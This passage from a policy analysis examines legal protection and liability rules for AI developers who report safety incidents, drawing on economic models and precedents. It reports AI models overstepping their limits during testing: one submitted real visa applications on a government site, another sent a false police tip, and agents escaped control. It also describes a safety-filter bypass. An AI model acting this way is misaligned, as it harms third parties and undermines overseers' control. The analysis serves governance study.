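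Under the same wording, the engineers' February messages and the logs of the requests that got through would stay open to discovery, because the company did not create them for the report. The engineers could also testify about what they saw. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). A man whose wife had died in a crash wanted the county's accident records, and the county relied on a federal law that protects data compiled for road-safety funding. The Court upheld the law but ruled that it covered what an agency had compiled for the funding programme, not accident reports that the sheriff had collected for police work and still held.

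The biologists' study is a harder case. The company would use it both to inform the agency and to decide how to retrain the filter, so it would probably fail a "sole purpose" test. A broader rule would protect it, but company lawyers could then label every safety test as preparation for a report. One compromise is to protect the company's analysis of what went wrong but not the measurements.

A developer should forfeit its protection if it knowingly files a false or incomplete report, misses the deadline or leaves the gap open without a good reason. Kolt and colleagues would also punish negligent misreporting. Courts would also need an exception that lets plaintiffs confront an executive with the report if the executive testifies that the filter had no known weakness.

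| Evidence about the filter | Could victims use it in court? |
|---|---|
| Report to the designated body | No, unless the developer forfeits protection or contradicts the report |
| Drafts written only for that report | No |
| Engineers' earlier messages and test logs | Yes |
| Engineers' testimony about what they saw | Yes |
| The biologists' later study | Depends on the statute's wording |
| System card describing the same gap | Yes |

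### Proposals from researchers and industry

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list legal liability among four obstacles that would discourage developers from reporting. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They propose a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on environmental and financial regulation. That phrase fits a use restriction well, since someone injured by a model sues over the model, not the report. But they do not draft a rule, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue for a broader reading.

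Developers would also have reasons to take part that are unrelated to liability. Only companies that contribute safety information would receive it from others. Companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

A more recent paper from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

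The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks voluntary exchange suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes a formal report to an authority after a defined event from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The forum argues that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties or legal liability, or if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. It also warns that if deadlines assume the investigation is finished, reports will be unreliable.

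In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. This private contract binds the companies, but a court could still order one of them to hand over what it had shared. The forum says the first year of the exchange led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe any or say how many reports its members exchanged.

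GovAI's and the forum's positions are compatible if near misses are reported through a protected voluntary channel and serious incidents through a compulsory one. After the AI agent escapes of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

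### Anthropic's disclosures

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done during testing without being told to. One model was asked to complete a mock US government form. The mock page did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, as Hoefer recounts. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself.

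Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline that began on discovery would have made little difference.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the White House to act. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, but they did not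 specify a penalty.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, took charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Anthropic volunteered the information and received a public warning in return. In November, the nonprofits sued, citing the police tip. Other developers could reasonably conclude that reporting is risky, although Anthropic might have fared worse if the State Department had traced the applications first.

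### Federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October three federal bodies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer describes its two main definitions:

- In a **control incident**, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
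- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The visa applications look like a control incident, but the gap in the biology filter does not. The guidance excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, and a user who words a harmful request as troubleshooting is deliberately getting around the safeguard. Michael's system is meant to cover jailbreaks, so it might accept a report about the filter. Developers need to know which channel applies before they can rely on any protection it offers.

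Under the guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root causes and write an after-action report. They can also send information about incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Hoefer points out that such a record could show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. Voluntary guidance cannot change the rules of evidence, so a court can order a developer to hand over the documents it creates by following this advice.

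### From warnings to leniency

The task force met again, in private, on Thursday 12 November. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) that, according to an unnamed official, the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. The official said it had told agencies that their standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Less than five weeks earlier, the task force had been threatening companies that reported late.

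A spokesperson gave a different impression of who would benefit, saying on the record that the task force had discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The statement, reported in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), treats national reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject. A bank attacked by an AI agent is a victim, while the agent's developer may be to blame, so leniency towards the bank is much easier to justify.

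A presidential memo dated 7 December tells agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, but companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. The protection would cover both companies and individuals, provided that they report in order to repair or prevent damage (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*).

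The memo reflects both parts of the middle position, since a company gets relief for reporting but remains responsible for the repair. But the memo starts a review and does not itself grant protection. It also concerns cybersecurity, so a developer whose agent had broken into another company's network might benefit, but one whose chatbot had explained how to culture a pathogen probably would not.

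### Smaller fines and private lawsuits

Federal agencies can decide not to punish a company that reports a problem, but they cannot stop an injured person from suing it in state court or a state attorney general from using a published report the way California's attorney general has used OpenAI's. Congress would have to pass a law to prevent either.

Congress has already protected the report but not the conduct for some cyber-threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 prevents lawsuits over the sharing itself when a company follows the act's procedures, and it limits how regulators can use what the company shares. It does not excuse the carelessness that let an attacker in. Temporary legislation keeps these protections in force until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress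 to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If protection for AI developers were also temporary, a developer deciding whether to report would have to wonder whether it would last as long as a lawsuit.

Fines and lawsuits can also differ greatly in size. Suppose an attack through the biology filter injures 50 people, who each lose $2 million, and the developer faces a maximum state fine of $1 million for a late report. Its lawyers think the victims have a 40% chance of winning $100 million without the report and a 60% chance with it. Filing the report would add $20 million to the expected damages, so even a complete waiver of the fine would be a poor reason to file. In Europe, where the fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue could reach $600 million, halving the fine would be a much better reason.

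A use restriction could remove the extra $20 million, but only if the victims cannot learn the same facts elsewhere. If the engineers' logs show the gap and the victims obtain them in discovery, their chance of winning rises to about 60% anyway, and the restriction is worth little to the developer. If the restriction also covers the logs, the developer saves $20 million at the victims' expense.

The restriction works best for documents that would not otherwise exist. Suppose that without the restriction, the company would fix the filter quietly and never write down why its tests missed the problem. With it, engineers write a frank analysis and send it to the agency, which can warn other developers. The victims still have the same 40% chance as without the scheme.

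This is the best argument for the middle position, but it also shows where the position is weak. Measurements would still be open to discovery, so a company that avoids measuring its filter because the result could be used in court would still have that reason to avoid it. Protecting new measurements as well would encourage more testing, but it would deny victims evidence that some companies would have produced anyway. Which effect is larger depends on how often fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing.

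### Secrecy and the people it affects

A confidential report helps the agency that receives it, but not a hospital that relies on the filter or a victim trying to find out which model an attacker used. The Express Tribune reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A protected channel could give companies an excuse to tell the public even less.

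A use restriction does not require secrecy. Congress could let the agency publish a report while barring plaintiffs from using it as evidence. Plaintiffs would then know which internal records to request in discovery, so developers would much prefer that the report stay confidential. But a scheme that also barred those records would come close to immunity.

If reports do stay confidential, other rules can protect the people affected:

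- The developer could have a separate duty to notify anyone its model has harmed or put at risk, as Anthropic eventually notified the Philadelphia police.
- The agency could publish each report after the developer has fixed the problem, or after a fixed period if it has not.
- The time limit for bringing a lawsuit could stop running until publication, so that victims don't lose their claims while the report is secret.

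Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from the reports that competitors and outside experts receive, while the government sees the full version. They admit that readers may be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran. This will happen often because so few companies build the most advanced models.

The secrecy objection is strongest when confidential reporting replaces public disclosure. It is much weaker against a scheme that adds protected reports to the system cards and incident reports the law already requires. Customers would have at least as much information as before, and the government would have more.

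### Regulators that depend on companies' goodwill

An agency that relies on voluntary reports has a reason to be lenient with the companies that file them, because punishing one may lead others to stop reporting. Over time, it could start treating the receipt of reports as its main achievement and overlook problems that companies report but never fix. The task force faces this risk because one of its leaders, Michael, is working out reporting standards with AI companies, while another, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take the same companies to court.

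In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer reports to a regulator if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets citizens' reports lead to regulatory audits.

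In the United States, NIST could receive the protected reports, since it sets standards and does not issue fines. Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission would still enforce the law, using evidence they gathered themselves. The European Union combines the two roles in its AI Office. OpenAI reported one of its incidents to that office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, and the office also helps enforce the rules that can lead to a fine.

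Congress could also make leniency visible by requiring the agency to publish how many reports it received, how many of the problems were fixed and how many penalties it waived. It could deny relief to a company that reported the same weakness twice. Private lawsuits offer a further safeguard, because a person injured by the filter's failure could still sue even if a regulator waived every penalty. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would have removed that safeguard.

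### Published weaknesses and attackers

A report about a safety filter can also show people how to get past it. The miss rate alone reveals fairly little. If 4% of harmful requests get through, 25 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success, so an attacker learns that repeated attempts may work unless the developer blocks the account first. The wording of requests that get through is much more dangerous to disclose, because it shows the attacker where to begin.

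Regulators and rival developers need that dangerous detail. Without knowing which requests got through, an agency cannot check a repair and a rival cannot tell whether its own filter has the same gap. This is a good reason for a confidential channel, even for people who dislike the legal protection that might come with it. Kolt and colleagues would also restrict access within the government, so that only some agencies learn of the most dangerous capabilities.

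A confidential channel also creates a new target, because an archive of unrepaired weaknesses in every major model would be very useful to a hostile government. Kolt and colleagues warn that outsiders could intercept the reports or the intended recipients could misuse them. The agency would need security at least as good as the developers' own before it asked for details.

Most weaknesses become less sensitive after a repair, which is a reason to delay publication rather than rule it out. Weaknesses in a model released for download are an exception, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold. The details of those weaknesses may remain dangerous for years.

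The risk from attackers does not justify keeping every failure confidential. When a medication model misplaces decimal points, nobody gains much by exploiting the error, and doctors who know about it can check the dose. That weakness should be public, whether or not the developer also gets protection for reporting it. For the biology filter, the developer could reasonably publish the miss rate and the test date, and give the wording that got past the filter only to the agency.

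## Whether liability makes developers avoid learning about failures

Fear of lawsuits can stop developers from testing their safety tools or make them test more, depending on what they stand to lose by not knowing about failures. People who want to reward disclosure often assume the first effect, and people who want to keep full liability often assume the second. Economists have modelled the choice of whether to test since the early 1980s, and there is some evidence of what companies do, though most of it comes from outside AI.

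### Why silence can give a seller away

In the earliest models, companies reveal bad news even if no law rewards or requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in each box. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, even without any competitors.

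Sellers with good news disclose it, which makes the silent ones look worse, so those with middling news disclose it too, until only those with the worst news have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman might as well reveal everything.

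A hospital can't check a filter's miss rate as easily as it can count apples. If it could, it would assume that a developer that left the rate out of its system card had a bad one, and developers would publish their rates to avoid that suspicion. For claims that are hard to check, Grossman's answer is a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer that trusted its filter could promise to pay for any harm the filter let through, and if it refused, customers would infer that it didn't trust the filter. Strict liability has much the same effect as making that promise compulsory.

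### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) and the research that followed it cover cases where outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news. A company with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never looked for problems.

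Suppose developers' miss rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and half of the developers have measured theirs, but customers don't know which half. A developer that knows its rate will publish it only if it is lower than the rate customers assume for silent developers. Customers can't tell whether a silent developer never tested or is hiding a bad result, so they assume the average across both groups, which is about 5.9%. Developers that measured a lower rate publish it. Those that measured a higher rate, about 7.9% on average, stay silent, and customers underestimate their miss rates.

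If a share *p* of developers has tested, the highest rate that anyone publishes is

10% × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

When 90% of developers have tested, they publish rates up to 7.6%. When everyone has tested and customers know it, the limit rises to 10% and developers disclose every result, as in Grossman's model. A law could therefore increase disclosure just by requiring developers to list the tests they have run, since a test listed without a result would look suspicious.

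Customers already know that the largest AI developers test their models, so a system card that left out biology entirely would worry them. But they can't know whether a developer has tested its biology filter on requests worded as laboratory troubleshooting, so if that result is missing, they have little reason to suspect the developer is hiding it.

Penalties for withholding information don't always increase disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller who has to pay damages if an investigator discovers that the seller withheld information. The damages are a multiple of the buyer's overpayment. Over a wide range of cases, raising that multiple makes the seller disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation if they have been cheated will pay more for something sold without disclosure, which makes withholding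 more profitable. This holds only while the expected penalty is smaller than the overpayment, for instance when investigators catch 30% of sellers who withhold information and damages are twice the overpayment.

In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled how companies report to investors and found that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news also leads companies to disclose less good news. They still concluded that stricter law might improve the flow of information overall.

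In all of these models, the pressure to disclose comes from buyers or investors, who pay less when they suspect a hidden problem. But the people an attacker would injure by getting past the biology filter are mostly not customers, so their fear of a bad filter doesn't lower its price. The developer therefore has much less commercial reason to be frank about that danger than about dosing errors in a hospital.

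### Duties to disclose and the decision to test

A law requiring companies to publish their test results would stop them from withholding results if they kept testing, but *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) shows why they might stop, even when tests cost nothing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result, a seller that publishes nothing can credibly claim that it hasn't tested, so it may choose not to test.

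*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest treatment of product safety. In its model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, companies advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones, so the only downside of testing is its cost. Companies that don't test also do worse under this rule, because customers suspect them of hiding bad results. A duty to disclose removes both of these incentives to test, so fewer companies do.

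A duty to disclose lets customers hear the bad news that companies have, but it also leads companies to learn less about their products, good or bad. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and say they found no simple way to predict which.

They then add liability to the model. Under negligence, the results barely change, because every company takes exactly the care the law requires and so never has to pay. Under strict liability, a duty to disclose makes no difference. Customers know that the company will compensate them fully, so they don't need to know the risk, and the company raises the price of a product it finds to be dangerous. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, a strictly liable company even wants to publish bad news, because it will then pay for fewer accidents. This requires that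 customers who ignore the advice lose their claim.

This model fits the biology filter badly in two ways. In the model, the victims are the company's customers, and the company decides how carefully to make its product before it learns the risk. It therefore can't use testing to find and fix flaws, which is the main reason to test a safety filter. The model probably understates what society loses when a developer decides not to look for flaws.

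Economists also disagree about whether companies left to themselves test too little. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Shavell's later model with Polinsky suggests that companies usually test too little under such a duty, because they receive only part of the benefit. When demand is linear, a company's gain from a test is exactly half of society's.

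*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* explains that a duty to disclose works best when the seller and buyer start out equally ignorant. If the seller already knows more, the duty no longer gives the ideal result, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure is better. The developer with the leaky filter already knows more than its buyers, because its engineers saw harmful requests get through before anyone proposed a study.

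Polinsky and Shavell note that none of this would matter if regulators could order exactly the right tests, but regulators don't know enough. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. Dahm, González and Porteiro (*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, 2018) found that closer monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

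### A $2 million test and a $40 million repair

Now suppose the developer can repair a flaw it finds. A test of its safety tool costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw. The flaw would cause $100 million of harm if left unrepaired, and repairing it would cost $40 million.

If the developer doesn't test, the expected harm is $30 million (0.3 × $100 million). Testing, and repairing any flaw, costs $14 million on average ($2 million + 0.3 × $40 million). Society is $16 million better off if the developer tests.

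Suppose courts make a developer that didn't test pay for only 20% of the harm, because victims struggle to prove that it should have tested. Not testing then costs the developer $6 million, while testing and fixing the flaw costs $14 million, so it doesn't test. Testing and leaving the flaw alone would cost $32 million if the test record let victims recover everything.

| Legal rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and acting | What the developer does | Expected harm |
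|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for 20% of the harm if untested | $6m | $14m | Doesn't test | $30m |
| Strict liability | $30m | $14m | Tests and repairs | None |
| Constructive knowledge, 50% chance of liability | $15m | $14m | Tests and repairs | None |
| Immunity for disclosure alone | $6m | $2m | Tests, publishes and leaves the flaw | $30m, less what users avoid |
| Immunity only after a repair | $6m | $14m | Doesn't test | $30m |
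| Immunity after a repair, plus relief from $10m of other expected liability | $6m | $4m | Tests and repairs | None |

Courts attribute constructive knowledge to a company that should have found out about a failure. This doctrine can lead a developer to test even if liability isn't certain. The developer tests once its chance of being liable for the whole harm passes about 47% ($14 million ÷ $30 million). Below that, the doctrine compensates some victims but doesn't change what the developer does.

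Immunity for disclosure alone does lead the developer to test, because publishing costs the developer $2 million and ignorance costs it $6 million. But the flaw remains, so society is worse off than if the developer had never looked unless users avoid at least $2 million of the expected harm. Users would have to avoid more than $18 million, or 60% of the harm, for publishing the flaw to do more good than repairing it. Doctors who check doses might avoid that much, but bystanders near the target of a biological attack could not.

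In this example, making immunity depend on a repair would not by itself make testing worthwhile. A repaired flaw causes no further harm, so it creates no new liability for the immunity to cover. The law would also have to lift at least $8 million of other expected liability, such as claims by people hurt before the repair. Lifting those claims would leave the injured people without that compensation.

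The result depends heavily on the price of the repair, and also on how likely a flaw seems. If the repair cost $10 million, testing and making any needed repair would cost $5 million on average, and the developer would test even under weak liability. Now suppose the repair has its original price, but the engineers' messages indicate that a flaw is 80% likely. Testing would then cost $34 million on average, because the developer would probably have to pay for a repair, while not testing would cost $16 million if victims still recover only 20%. The developer has more reason to avoid the study than before, unless the messages also make a court more likely to punish it for not looking.

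Real repairs are also incomplete. Suppose retraining prevents $80 million of the $100 million in harm, and the test records raise the share that victims recover for the rest from 20% to 60%. Testing and repairing then cost the developer $17.6 million. A rule that kept the records out of court would save it $2.4 million, far too little to make it test. In this example, the developer avoids the test mainly because repairs are expensive and its expected liability without testing is low. The evidence the test would create is a minor reason, so a use restriction would change the decision only for a developer that was already close to testing.

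These numbers are invented, and they leave out customers, reputation and conscience. Whether real companies reason this way is a matter for evidence.

### Untested chemicals

The law professor Wendy Wagner made the best-known case that liability makes manufacturers avoid learning about their products' dangers in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who believe a chemical made them ill have to prove that it can cause their illness. That usually takes long-term studies, which the manufacturer is best placed to run. Most victims have no case without these studies, whereas the results may lead to many lawsuits. Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that had skipped basic tests would have to show that its product did not cause the illness.

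Companies left many chemicals untested. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that no toxicity information was available for nearly four-fifths of the chemicals sold in large volumes. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency looked for six basic kinds of safety data on almost 3,000 chemicals that US companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found a full set for 7% and no data for 43%. A full set of tests cost roughly $200,000 per chemical, which was little for a product sold on that scale.

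But these surveys measured how much data was missing, not why companies hadn't collected it. Wagner's legal argument fits the pattern, but so does another explanation, which is that US law at the time did not require basic testing for most chemicals already on the market. Lawsuits over toxic products were much rarer in Europe, yet a 1999 study for the European Commission found a full basic set of data for only 14% of high-volume chemicals and none of that data for 21%. European companies had tested somewhat more, but the gaps were still large, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. Companies on both continents also had little reason to pay for tests that nobody required.

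After the American agency's figures embarrassed the industry, companies volunteered to supply basic data on more than 2,000 chemicals and got no protection from lawsuits in return. That is hard to explain if liability was the main obstacle.

### Lawyers and cyberattack investigations

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) provides more direct evidence that legal advice changes what companies find out. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people who work on the response to cyberattacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. After an attack, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators themselves, hoping that privilege will keep the findings out of court.

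According to the interviewees, some lawyers then tell investigators to leave out recommendations for improving security, because a plaintiff could later ask why the company had not followed them. Lawyers also limit contact between investigators and the company's own engineers, restrict who may read the findings, or ask for no written report. As a result, the people who have to prevent further attacks may never learn exactly how the original attack happened.

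Court rulings gave lawyers reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 data breach, partly because the bank already had a contract with the same firm for similar work. After that ruling, a report written as ordinary business carried more legal risk than one written as legal advice, even if it was more useful.

The study relies on what insiders remembered and chose to say, and it could not measure how many later attacks succeeded because of missing reports. It also concerns investigations after an attack, when a company has to find the intruder before it can restore its systems. In these accounts, lawyers changed what people wrote down and who saw it, but they rarely stopped anyone from investigating. For AI, this supports the narrow case for protecting frank written analysis more than the idea that developers will stop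 testing altogether.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest recent example of a company whose internal research was used against it in lawsuits. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked studies in which Meta's researchers found that Instagram made some teenagers feel worse about themselves. Dozens of states cited the company's research when they sued it in October 2023.

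In one of those cases, Judge Yvonne Williams of Washington, DC, ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not keep certain communications with its lawyers secret. Williams found evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove" or "block" parts of their work on harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. She applied the exception to attorney-client privilege for advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. The exception requires only preliminary evidence, so the ruling does not establish that Meta deceived anyone. Meta said the discussions were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted any findings.

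In court papers unsealed in November 2025, lawyers for school districts claimed that Meta had shut down a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after unfavourable early results. People who left Facebook for a week had reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. If the school districts are right, this is the behaviour that supporters of a safe harbour fear, although a company might also drop such a study to protect its reputation or revenue.

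Meta's experience could lead another company's lawyers to conclude that research on harm is dangerous to have. They could also conclude that suppressing it is worse, since a judge may see their advice to do so.

### What is known about AI developers

There is very little direct evidence that legal advice leads AI developers to avoid or narrow tests. Nothing like the Meta ruling has emerged about AI model testing. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may weaken testing, but this is a prediction.

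The lack of evidence proves little, because lawyers' advice is usually privileged and a study that nobody ran leaves few records. Discovery in the Raines' case or in California's suit against OpenAI could produce some evidence. Drafts of test plans would be especially informative, because they could show whether a developer removed a test and who asked for the change.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is sometimes mentioned in this debate, but the facts are disputed. The company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

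The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals might discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

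As reported, neither OpenAI nor the researchers say that the company cancelled a test or acted out of fear of lawsuits. If OpenAI is right, the case is about confidentiality and has no bearing on whether developers test. If the researchers are right, employees may become reluctant to share what they find with outsiders, even if testing continues. A safe harbour for companies would do little to reduce that reluctance, because the people at risk were employees. Protecting staff who speak to outside evaluators would address it more directly.

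### Customers, insurers and reputation

Developers have reasons to test besides liability. They can't improve a filter without measuring it, and after a serious accident they could lose customers and political support as well as pay damages. A hospital or bank can refuse to buy a model until it sees test results, and its contract can require the developer to report new faults. These pressures are strongest where customers would suffer from a failure. A bank that loses money through an AI agent's mistake will demand better tests, but it has less reason to ask how often a chatbot helps a stranger make a pathogen.

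Insurers could add to the pressure to test, because they pay when something goes wrong and can set conditions in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) urges insurers of AI agents to carry out performance evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), or to require their customers to do so. Insurers would use the scores to help set prices, since models change too quickly for past claims to be a reliable guide. After a major claim, they might require a structured report of what went wrong before they paid. A company that had declined to test would then pay more for insurance or go without it, whatever a court later decided about constructive knowledge.

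Most insurers do not work this way yet. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that never mention it, so nobody has priced it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and an insurer who believes that has little reason to ask for a miss rate. But in another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

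Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies instead. The report advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A hospital whose policy had this exclusion would have to bear such a loss itself or recover it from the developer, which gives it more reason to ask the developer for test results. Employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the report, and the lead author works for a company set up to insure AI, so some of them would benefit from the market they describe. For the largest disasters, the report predicts that ordinary insurance will be insufficient and suggests other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models and government backstops.

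Insurance can also discourage candour. A plaintiff may try to obtain the scores and reports that an insurer collects, and a company that fears this may prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions. In the cyber interviews, participants described lawyers who withheld investigators' findings from insurers for similar reasons.

Developers have disclosed information plainly useful to future plaintiffs without any legal reward, which is the strongest evidence against a general retreat from testing. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's refusals of harmless requests in its system card, although they had doubled. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it released its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, along with the share of difficult conversations its new model still handled badly. Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications and the Philadelphia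 police about the false tip.

These examples show that the prospect of lawsuits does not always stop a large developer from measuring a problem or admitting it, but we can't tell from them how many other problems went unmeasured. They also come from companies with safety teams and close attention from the press and governments, and a smaller developer might behave differently. Some of the figures fit the economists' prediction that companies publish what makes them look good. OpenAI, for instance, reported its results on suicide conversations alongside a large improvement over the previous model.

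The theory fits even better with California's allegation that OpenAI told the public about far fewer incidents than it admitted to investigators. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was looking for failures and finding them. Outsiders could not tell how many it had found, so until the state demanded an answer, they had no reason to treat its silence about the rest as bad news.

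## Whether rewards for disclosure have worked in other fields

For about fifty years, lawmakers have offered polluters, pilots, hospitals and listed companies various rewards for admitting problems. The evidence is best for pollution, where companies were known to complain that regulators fined them for problems they had reported themselves. In the early 1990s, the Coors brewing company studied its own air emissions, found that they were much higher than anyone had thought, and told Colorado's regulators. The state fined it about $1 million, though the company later settled for much less. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) notes several such cases, in which companies paid fines for problems that regulators might never have found.

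### A discount for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a company should pay if it reports its own violation. Suppose a factory that dumps waste has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to anyone who confesses, the factory will prefer to confess, and dumping will be deterred almost as much as before. In general, if inspectors catch a share *p* of violators and fine them *F*, a self-reporter should pay just under *p* × *F*. The regulator no longer has to find the violators who confess, and those violators avoid the risk of the full fine by paying a smaller, certain one.

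This reward reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it, because otherwise the factory could dump its waste, report itself and keep the savings. By the same formula, if a developer faced a $1 million penalty for an incident and the state had a 30% chance of discovering it, the developer should pay just under $300,000 for reporting it first.

The model assumes that violators already know what they have done, so it fits a developer that has counted its agents' escapes better than one that has never measured how well its biology filter works. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that must investigate to learn whether they have committed violations. They found that conventional remedies don't give such companies the right incentives, and proposed making fines depend on how much effort a company put into investigating.

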